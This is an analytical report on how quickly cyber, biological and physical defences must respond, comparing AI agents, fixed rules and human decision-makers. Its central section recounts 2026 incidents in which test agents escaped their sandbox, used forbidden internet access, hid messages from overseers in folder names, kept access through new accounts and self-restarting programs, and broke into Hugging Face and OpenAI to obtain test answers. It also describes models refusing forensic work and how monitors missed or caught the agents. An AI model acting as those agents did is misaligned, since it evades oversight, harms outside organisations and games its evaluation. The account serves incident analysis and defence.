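Vendors often cite the shrinking times as evidence that AI has made attackers faster. Palo Alto Networks attributes its 72 minutes to AI. Kutscher, however, does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and writes that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Criminals can become much faster without AI, as the 22-second hand-off shows. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) argues that attackers have automated their work for decades and that generative AI is "one of the slowest forms of automation". Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry worm in 2017, writes that it could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

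An agent built on a language model has to generate text each time it chooses a step, while a worm runs compiled code that chooses nothing. If an attack needs k decisions in sequence, each decision takes t seconds, and the tools take m seconds to run, then

attack time = kt + m.

For example, an agent that makes 40 decisions at 15 seconds each and spends 10 minutes scanning and copying takes 20 minutes. That is faster than the average breakout time but far slower than the fastest, which was 27 seconds. That leaves time for only one such decision, so the attacker had almost certainly prepared the moves in advance.

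This makes it hard for an attacker to be both very fast and very adaptive. The fastest attacks follow a script, which a fixed rule may be able to anticipate, while an attacker that stops to think also gives defenders time. An agent can partly escape this trade-off by writing a script, launching it and thinking again only when the script fails. Faster models would shrink t, and many agents can work at once, as hundreds did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But working in parallel doesn't help when each decision depends on the result of the last.

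Defensive agents also need time to choose a response. An agent that took one minute to respond to Slammer would have let the worm double seven times, turning 100 infected machines into about 13,000. A prepared rule that blocked the port Slammer used would have reacted at once.

Tests of AI's hacking ability are limited evidence of how fast an AI could carry out a real intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI agent may finish much sooner or later. XBOW timed its AI against a human tester, but on separate challenges, where the AI could work on many at once. A real intrusion is a sequence of steps, and the agent may have to wait for an employee to log in or work slowly to avoid setting off an alarm.

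### The time left at each stage

The table converts the timings into decision deadlines. For the flaw, it uses the 8 hours to notice and 24 hours to patch from the earlier example. The other deadlines are based on the assumption that the alert comes 5 minutes after the attack begins and that isolating a machine or ending a session takes 2 minutes. As in the phishing case, an analyst on duty needs 15 minutes to decide, and one who has to be woken needs 50.

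| Stage | Time to harm | Decision deadline | Who can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw after attack code is public | 48 hours | 16 hours | People |
| Move to a second machine, average | 29 minutes | 22 minutes | An analyst on duty |
| Move to a second machine, fastest | 27 seconds | Below zero | Nobody |
| Data theft, fastest quarter | 72 minutes | 65 minutes | Either analyst |
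| Data theft through a hijacked account, fast case | Under 5 minutes | Below zero | Nobody |
| Destruction, the one timed case | More than 70 minutes | More than 63 minutes | Either analyst |
| Slammer reaches half its victims, by the equation | 2.3 minutes | Below zero | Nobody |

People therefore have hours or days to deal with most new flaws, but only minutes to stop an intruder from spreading or stealing data. They may have an hour or more to prevent destruction, though a single case is weak evidence for this. Where the deadline passes before the defender detects the attack, detection has to improve before it matters who or what decides. In the 27-second intrusion, an alert after 10 seconds and an isolation step lasting 5 seconds would leave 12 seconds for the decision. That would be enough for a fixed rule, but not for an agent that thinks for 15 seconds.

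A defensive agent has its clearest advantage against the average intruder at night, when the 22-minute deadline is too short for an analyst who has to be woken but long enough for an agent to investigate and take several steps. A company could instead pay for a night shift, or use a rule that isolates any suspicious machine until an analyst can reconnect it in the morning.

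## How were the AI agents that entered real systems in 2026 noticed and stopped?

People directed most of the attacks timed so far. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems without anyone telling them to, so there is now some direct evidence of how well defenders notice and stop them. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is unusually well documented publicly because both companies published timelines. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws, without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents got out of their isolated test environment through flaws in a server they were allowed to use, then went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face, where they guessed the answers were stored.

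### Warnings at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), some of the agents began leaving notes for one another in May, two months before the attack, on an internal package server from which they could download software. By 26 May they were also using the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at around that time, but the server stayed in use for another 40 days.

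On 26 June the agents gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alert. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the server, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The agents first stole data from Hugging Face two weeks later, so the staff had far more time than they needed to make this decision. A defensive agent would have helped only if it had judged the evidence better than they did.

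Late on 4 July the server crashed under the agents' heavy use. While restoring it, staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control, and they took the server offline. By then the agents had held administrator rights for nine days. Staff removed a shared password, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again. They also set up a new message system by writing messages into folder names. These agents ran on a research model that had been trained while the first message system existed, so repairing the server did not undo what the model had learned.

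This supports the argument that prepared responses fail against an attacker that adapts, since staff had blocked only the routes they knew about. But staff could have left the tests switched off until somebody explained the break-in, a cruder response that would have worked whichever route the agents tried next.

OpenAI later found that the test itself had also encouraged agents to look for a way out. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Fixing or removing them might have prevented much of the trouble.

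### A weekend at Hugging Face

On Saturday 11 July, at 04:38 UTC, a Hugging Face server opened a dataset that an agent had built to exploit it. The server returned login details for internal systems, which the agents shared among themselves 26 minutes later. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on the company's servers. At 22:43 they used a stolen login to gain administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers that run the company's services), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents downloaded source code early on Monday. They took their last action at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut network access and about 58 hours after the break-in began.

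On the Saturday alone the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. No analyst could have responded to each one, but cutting network access stopped them all at once. By the time staff did this, however, the agents had already downloaded a 731-megabyte private file for another security test, CyberGym, on the Sunday, so they may have had little reason to resist.

The previous section assumed an alert five minutes after an attack starts and two minutes to carry out the response. On those assumptions, Hugging Face had 19 minutes to stop the agents from sharing the first login details. That was enough time for an analyst on duty to decide, but not for one who had to be woken. The company had about 18 hours to stop the agents from gaining control of several clusters. Even if the first clear alarm had come only when the agents began running commands, staff would have had six and a half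 hours to prevent that.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI-assisted detection with finding the attack, because a language model that sorts its security data connected several separate signals. But noze reports that the system did not raise the priority of the alerts during the attack, so nobody saw how they fit together. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* instead reports that the AI did connect the signals, but the alert never reached the on-call team. In both accounts, the delay was in getting the first signals to someone who could act on them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

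The agents' early probes were weak signals that each fell below the threshold for an alarm, according to the security training organisation SANS. A predictor can deal with this by adding them up. Suppose the chance of an intrusion is 1 in 1,000 before any signals arrive, and each signal is three times as likely if there is an intruder. If the signals are independent, then after n of them

odds of an intrusion = 3ⁿ / 999.

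One signal raises the probability to only 0.3%, but six together raise it to 42% and seven to 69%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, a system that judged each signal separately would never raise the alarm, while one that combined them would raise it at the seventh. Combining signals this way does not require an AI agent, though the probability would rise more slowly if the signals shared a cause, as real ones often do.

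Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what had happened. They went through more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuilt the timeline in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers.

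The attackers had encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Decoding the traffic recovered the rest, which defenders needed to know which passwords to replace. These agents may have made the recovery much faster, but noze attributes the end of the attack to the security team cutting network access.

### A second break-in, at OpenAI

On Sunday 19 July, agents in another ExploitGym run broke into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool's sensors. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and solved their assigned task at 17:34.

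A faster response would have helped here, but it didn't have to be very fast. Staff had two hours and 40 minutes between the alert and the theft of the secrets, enough time for someone to respond even if they had to be woken. A rule that paused any test after such an alert would also have worked.

Better cleanup might have prevented the break-in altogether. On 13 July, other agents had stolen a signing key that let anyone holding it create valid administrator logins. They left the key in storage that anyone on the network could read, and it still worked six days later, so the new agents didn't need a hidden program running on the server to get in.

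In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. All of this cleanup took place on computers that OpenAI controlled, so its staff needed nobody else's permission.

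OpenAI also learned late that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the two companies had compared findings as soon as the attack ended on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the second break-in.

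### Would a faster response have helped?

In each of the three episodes, software raised an alarm and people took the step that ended the attack.

| Incident | Who noticed, and how | Time until staff stopped it | What stopped it | Would a faster response have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misuse OpenAI's package server, from 26 May | An OpenAI team saw it at around the same time; a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June | 40 days | Staff took the server offline | Only with better judgement, since staff saw the warnings and let the test continue |
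| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection connected several signals | 58 hours | Staff cut network access | Yes, but staff needed a clear alarm first |
| Agents break into OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Five and a half hours after the alert | Staff stopped the test | Yes, if staff had acted within about two and a half hours |

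None of these cases required a decision within seconds. Meeting the shortest deadline, 19 minutes to contain the first stolen logins at Hugging Face, would have required an analyst on duty or a rule that replaced the passwords automatically. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

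Configuration mattered too, since the login that opened several Hugging Face clusters had such wide permissions only because of a setup error. In its timeline, the company concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Speed helped the agents because they could try thousands of routes until a few worked, but that is also a reason to fix the weaknesses beforehand.

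OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor is an AI that checks the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and did not publish the monitor's false positive rate. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, because staff had already misjudged the alert on 27 June.

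A change in procedure may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. On 19 July, if staff had received the alert at once and followed this rule, they would have stopped the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents reached the secrets.

OpenAI also tested a guardrail on records of the incident. In its coding product, a second model reviews actions that need special permission before the agent can take them. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The guardrail is close to the one Bengio and his colleagues propose, but only OpenAI could have used it, because the agents were its own. The tests replayed what the agents had done without a reviewer, so they don't show how the agents would have behaved if a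 reviewer had blocked their actions.

### How much the cases can show

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, so defenders who learned of the danger from it could not have responded in time, however fast their tools were.

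METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Without that, only a few cases have timings detailed enough to compare. Those cases exclude any break-in that nobody noticed, so detection may be slower than they suggest.

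Most of the documented cases also began as tests. Schneier, a security expert, compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Criminals who release agents on purpose may give them better tools for staying hidden. In July the security vendor Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack outside the laboratory (Fortune, 2026). That would be closer to what defenders fear than an escaped test, although Sysdig sells defences against such attacks.

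OpenAI's agents were trying to get answers to a test, not to survive by any means. Hugging Face found that they had made every destructive request to its cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. They took some steps to keep their access, such as creating accounts and setting up self-restarting programs on eleven servers. But an agent trying to survive by any means could have spread to more places before anyone acted, or deleted backups to slow the recovery. Cutting network access might not have been enough to stop it.

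Outside investigators have checked only part of the record. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the message system. But they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope, as Redwood Research explains. The missed warnings in May and June and the slow response on 19 July fall outside that period, so almost all the evidence about them comes from OpenAI.

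## How fast must biological defence respond?

OpenAI's agents acted every 11 seconds at Hugging Face, but a disease spreads only as fast as people infect one another. Someone who catches it usually takes days to become infectious, so defenders have days or weeks to make decisions that they would have to make in minutes during a network intrusion. Their responses also take longer, because people have to collect samples, make doses and wait for immune systems to react.

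Defenders get several chances to act. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, and laboratories can spot a new disease early by reading genetic material. Respirators and clean air can then slow its spread while researchers develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

### An outbreak that doubles every three days

Suppose officials discover a new disease when 100 people have caught it, and the number doubles every three days. After t days, the total is

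N = 100 × 2^(t/3).

That makes 102,400 cases on day 30. If nothing slowed the growth, the total would pass the world's population, about 8.2 billion, on day 79. Real epidemics slow sooner, because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. Even so, most of the world could catch it before day 100.

In an outbreak that grows 26% a day, an hour's delay means about 1% more cases. The Slammer computer worm, by contrast, could double seven times in a minute. Officials facing a biological outbreak can therefore usually take an hour to think, and an AI that decided in seconds would gain them little. But if they argued for two weeks, the outbreak would grow 25-fold.

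### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, and someone trying to build a pathogen might have to do the same. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual check in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The seller compares each order with sequences linked to known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

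An attacker can't rush a DNA company's screening decision, because the company keeps the DNA until it has decided. Staff can spend a week on a suspicious order, and at worst they delay an honest customer. Screening also suits LawZero's guardrail, because withholding an order is the safe choice here.

A better predictor could recognise dangerous designs that don't resemble anything in the databases. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study came out.

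A narrow agent could help with false positives. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and the software flags all the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would investigate about 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one. An agent could confirm where each customer works and what the laboratory studies, and a person would still decide whether to refuse an order.

Neither tool helps when a seller doesn't screen at all. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system has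 not authorised, a fixed rule that works without a person present. Privately funded laboratories and individuals remain outside the policy, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to include them.

Other gaps would remain even then. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall worries about benchtop machines already in use, which the policy does not cover, and about ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA. The rules also apply only in the United States, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt them to keep access to the American market.

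Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, with 90% of suppliers catching dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who tried several suppliers would probably get an order through, but would also very likely trigger a report along the way. Investigators would need to act on that report before the attacker finished the laboratory work, so they would probably have days or weeks.

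### Noticing a new disease

Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, can reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to test for. Most of the delay comes from handling the samples. Suppose a city samples its sewage weekly, then needs two days for transport, two for laboratory work and one for an analyst to read the results. On average, a pathogen that has just become detectable waits three and a half days for the next sample, so the alarm comes after eight and a half days. An AI that read the results instantly would save one day. Sampling daily would save three days, which in the example outbreak would halve the number of cases at the time of the alarm.

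Predictors can still help by recognising unfamiliar sequences. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. An agent could also choose where to sample next, but someone would have to collect the sample.

Many countries lack the basic systems that any of these tools would need. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress on vaccines, drugs and tests, found that the outbreaks of 2025, including mpox, Ebola, Marburg and measles, exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection (IPPS, 2026).

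Human decisions can also take days. In 2026 a large outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus, began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An international emergency was declared 12 days after the first reports to the World Health Organization, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). That is much faster, but a disease that doubled every three days would still grow sixteenfold in that time.

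Officials could shorten this delay by agreeing on the trigger in advance. In 2022 Saville of CEPI, a nonprofit that funds vaccines for epidemics, listed possible triggers for starting vaccine development, including confirmed spread between people, high severity and the failure of control measures (Healio, 2022). A rule based on such criteria needs a predictor to estimate whether they are met, but not an agent.

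### Respirators and clean air

Whether people have respirators when an outbreak starts depends mainly on whether someone stockpiled them. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the test particles, though a poor fit lets more through. For a disease that spreads through the air, a simple model gives the chance of infection as

P = 1 − e^(−d),

where d is the average number of infectious doses a person breathes in. Doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves d. This cuts the chance of infection from 18% to 9.5% if d was 0.2, but only from 95% to 78% if d was 3. A well-fitting respirator would reduce a d of 3 to 0.15, and the chance to 14%. Clean air therefore does most in places where exposure is moderate, while people who work beside patients also need respirators.

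In the example outbreak, if each person infects others six days after catching the disease, a three-day doubling time means that one case leads to four. Growth stops only if that number falls to one, a cut of 75%. If respirators halved transmission and cleaner air halved what remained, the two together would just achieve this. Smaller cuts would still buy a lot of time:

| Doubling time | Cases on day 30 | Cases on day 100 |
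|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 102,400 | Most of the world |
| 6 days | 3,200 | 10.4 million |
| 10 days | 800 | 102,400 |
| 20 days | 283 | 3,200 |

People would have to cut transmission by 62% to lengthen the doubling time to ten days. The outbreak would then be as large on day 100 as an unchecked outbreak would be on day 30.

A predictor could estimate where the disease will arrive next, and a standing rule could release stockpiles there as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. An agent might organise deliveries better, but it can't make people wear respirators or supply ones that nobody bought. Air-cleaning equipment that is already running works without any decision during the outbreak. But it would do little against Bundibugyo, which spreads through bodily fluids, so gloves, gowns and isolation matter more for that virus.

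### Designing tests, drugs and vaccines

AI has already made the design stage much faster. An early example is ADAPT, a system published in 2022 by researchers at the Broad Institute and elsewhere, which designed genetic tests for 1,933 viruses that infect vertebrates, taking less than two hours for most of them. For antibodies, Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 model had produced at least one working binder for half of 52 target proteins, with no more than 20 designs tested in the laboratory for each. The company went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks. These are the company's own results, and a binder is only a starting point for a drug.

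Predictors can also help people decide what to put in a vaccine. Because flu vaccines take about six months to make, the World Health Organization has to choose the strains long before the flu season. In 2025, MIT researchers tested VaxSeer, a model that predicts which strains will spread and how well a vaccine would match them. They ran it on ten past seasons. For H3N2, a major type of flu, its choices would have matched the circulating viruses better than the official ones in nine of the ten. Officials need only a forecast for this task, and they have plenty of time to act on it.

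Some newer work does use agents. In 2025 a Stanford-led team published a "virtual lab" in which several language-model agents, with occasional guidance from a human researcher, planned how to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents produced 92 designs, and in laboratory tests two bound better to recent variants and still bound well to the original virus. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The Hindustan Times reports that the cost of producing a test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. Agents can speed up research, though neither experiment compared an agent with a person using the same prediction tools.

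Faster design helps less when many drug candidates are already waiting for further testing. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* describes treatments as a critical gap, with falling funding and most candidates stuck at Phase 1, the first stage of human testing. More designs would add to that backlog unless somebody paid for the later trials.

### The 100 Days Mission

The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets out a plan to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In January 2026 the fifth annual review of the plan found that the target was not yet achievable in many areas (Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026)).

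The Bundibugyo outbreak tested the speed of biological defence in practice. Within three days of the emergency declaration, CEPI activated six networks it had set up beforehand, covering areas such as manufacturing, clinical research and regulation. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford University's vaccine, which went from concept to clinical trials in eight weeks (Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*). Lurie and Kelland report that volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case.

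Progress was then much slower. On 30 November, more than four months after those first doses, researchers began testing whether the Oxford vaccine prevents disease, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The trial had started in October with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the related Ebola virus.

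Even if AI had eliminated the eight weeks from concept to clinic, about 150 of the roughly 209 days between the first report and 30 November would have remained. The disease was also spreading far more slowly than the one in the example. The World Health Organization's director reported 4,449 cases by 12 August (Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine*), so cases took about 11 weeks to double after that, although the two counts may use different definitions.

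An efficacy trial is slow partly because researchers have to wait for people to become infected. Suppose they need 50 cases among unvaccinated participants. If one person in 1,000 catches the disease during the trial, they need 50,000 unvaccinated people. If they enrol contacts of known patients and one in 50 catches it, they need only 2,500. The Bundibugyo trial enrols such contacts, but researchers still have to observe each one for weeks because Ebola symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear. A predictor might shorten the wait by estimating protection from blood tests, but researchers would first need results from earlier trials to show that the estimates were reliable.

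Manufacturing adds further delays. According to an article in the PDA Letter, a pharmaceutical industry publication, vaccine makers could save the most time in the steps that rely on living cells and in the testing of finished batches. The standard contamination test takes 14 days because laboratories have to wait to see whether any microbes grow. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the Serum Institute reduced the effect of these delays by making about 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In a global pandemic, that would be one dose for every 13,000 people.

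Some of the delay was administrative. In mid-October the trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval (CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026)), and CEPI had been asking for $128 million in emergency funding since August. AI could prepare the paperwork faster, but regulators and funders would still have to make the decisions. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, recommend doing much of this work before an outbreak by taking vaccines against representative pathogens through early trials, agreeing on approval for a vaccine technology as a whole, and keeping factories ready.

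Even a vaccine that met the target would arrive too late for the example outbreak, which would have reached most of the world by then. Lucera (2026), in *From pandemic to preparedness*, points out that the plan's 100 days start only once someone has detected and characterised the threat. Doses must then reach people and take effect. The vaccine can prevent most of the harm only if other measures keep the outbreak small until then. If they stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 3,200 cases on day 100, few enough to trace and vaccinate their contacts.

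### An attack with several pathogens

An AI-directed attack could be much harder to handle than a single outbreak. The attacker might release several pathogens at once, forcing defenders to divide laboratories, factories and trial sites among them. If the world could test two vaccines at a time and each trial took four months, testing one vaccine for each of six pathogens would take a year. The attacker could also watch which countermeasures worked and prepare ways around them.

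An attacker can't send new instructions to a pathogen that is already spreading. It may mutate, but to change it deliberately, the attacker has to return to the laboratory and release something else. An AI without access to a laboratory needs people to do this physical work. In a 2025 experiment, AI models frequently gave novices incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and an attacker with trained staff would depend less on their advice.

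Attackers would still have one lasting advantage, because they need no safety trials, approval or public trust. If an attacker needed two months to prepare each new pathogen and defenders needed seven to produce each vaccine, defenders would fall further behind with every release. Agents that ran automated laboratories around the clock might narrow the gap, but this supports using them in research more than letting them direct the response to an outbreak. Respirators and clean air would be even more useful against airborne pathogens, because they work even when defenders don't know which pathogen is spreading.

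An attacker could also combine the release with a cyberattack on hospitals, vaccine factories or the software that screens DNA orders. Defenders would then have minutes to protect those systems, even though they would have days to respond to the disease.

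## How fast must physical defence respond?

Officials fighting an epidemic can usually take an hour to think, but engineers protecting a power grid may have a tenth of a second to respond. Grids and missile defences have therefore relied for decades on machines that act without waiting for people. These systems are the best evidence of what defenders need when they have very little time.

### Why a grid can rely on fixed rules

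When lightning strikes a high-voltage line or a tree falls across it, the current can jump to ten times its normal level. Heating grows with the square of the current, so the line heats up 100 times as fast. A device called a protective relay monitors the current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when they fall outside preset limits. The relay typically detects the fault within about a sixtieth of a second, and the whole response takes about a tenth of a second.

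A sudden loss of supply is nearly as urgent. The generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / 2H.

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of demand, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could meet full demand. Suppose a region with a frequency of 60 Hz and an H of 4 seconds loses its link to its neighbours, which provided 20% of its supply. The frequency falls by 60 × 0.2 / 8 = 1.5 Hz per second. It reaches 59.5 Hz after a third of a second and 57 Hz after two seconds. Around that level, generators start disconnecting to avoid damage, which makes the shortfall worse.

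Automatic load shedding stops a fall in grid frequency by disconnecting blocks of customers as the frequency passes preset levels, often starting near 59.5 Hz. Disconnecting 20% of demand offsets a supply shortfall of the same size. An AI agent that needed 15 seconds for each decision would be too slow for this, as a person would be. The fixed rule works because the frequency measures the danger directly, and the remedy is the same whether a storm or a saboteur caused the shortfall. Mistakes also do fairly little harm, since a wrongly disconnected neighbourhood can soon be reconnected.

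Fixed rules can still fail when each device sees only its own part of the grid. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio mistook heavy load on a power line for a short circuit and disconnected the line. Other lines then overloaded and tripped, and within about seven minutes around 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. But the first important line had failed an hour earlier. The local operators didn't realise how serious this was because their alarm software had stopped working. American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland in time would have prevented the cascade. People had enough time to make that decision, but they needed a working alarm.

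### How long a ship has to stop a missile

A ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is roughly

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres up would see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. Suppose the ship must hit it at least 2 km out, needs 5 seconds to confirm the track, and needs another 5 seconds to launch an interceptor and reach the missile. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the 26 km in 29 seconds, so the crew has 19 seconds to decide. The table extends this example to slower targets and to several arriving together, with one officer checking them in turn. The drone flies higher, and the example assumes the radar sees it from 30 km.

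| Target | Decision deadline for one | Time for each of 8 | Time for each of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile, 900 metres per second | 19 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Slower missile, 300 metres per second | 77 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Long-range drone, 50 metres per second | 9 minutes | 69 seconds | 11 seconds |

An officer who needed 15 seconds to check a target could handle any one of these if it arrived alone, but would run out of time against eight missiles at once, even of the slower kind. Large numbers can therefore force defenders to automate even when each weapon is slow, although more officers would also help.

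Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many US Navy ships, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without further orders once the crew switches it to automatic, though the crew can still stop it from firing. The US Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles from the ground, needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step, but he criticises the automatic mode for giving operators few chances to influence what the system does.

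### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The US rules for these weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the directive bans no type of weapon but determines which ones need extra review. Normally three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

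The directive waives this senior review for some weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on them. The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack, which tries to overwhelm the defence with numbers. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

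A supervising operator must be able to step in but need not approve each shot. The weapon must stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. In this report's terms, the exemption allows a pre-authorised response, limited by place, type of target and kind of attack. The military must also test exempt weapons against adversaries that adapt. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it sets no limits on an agent that defends a military network.

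These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. Patriots also apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

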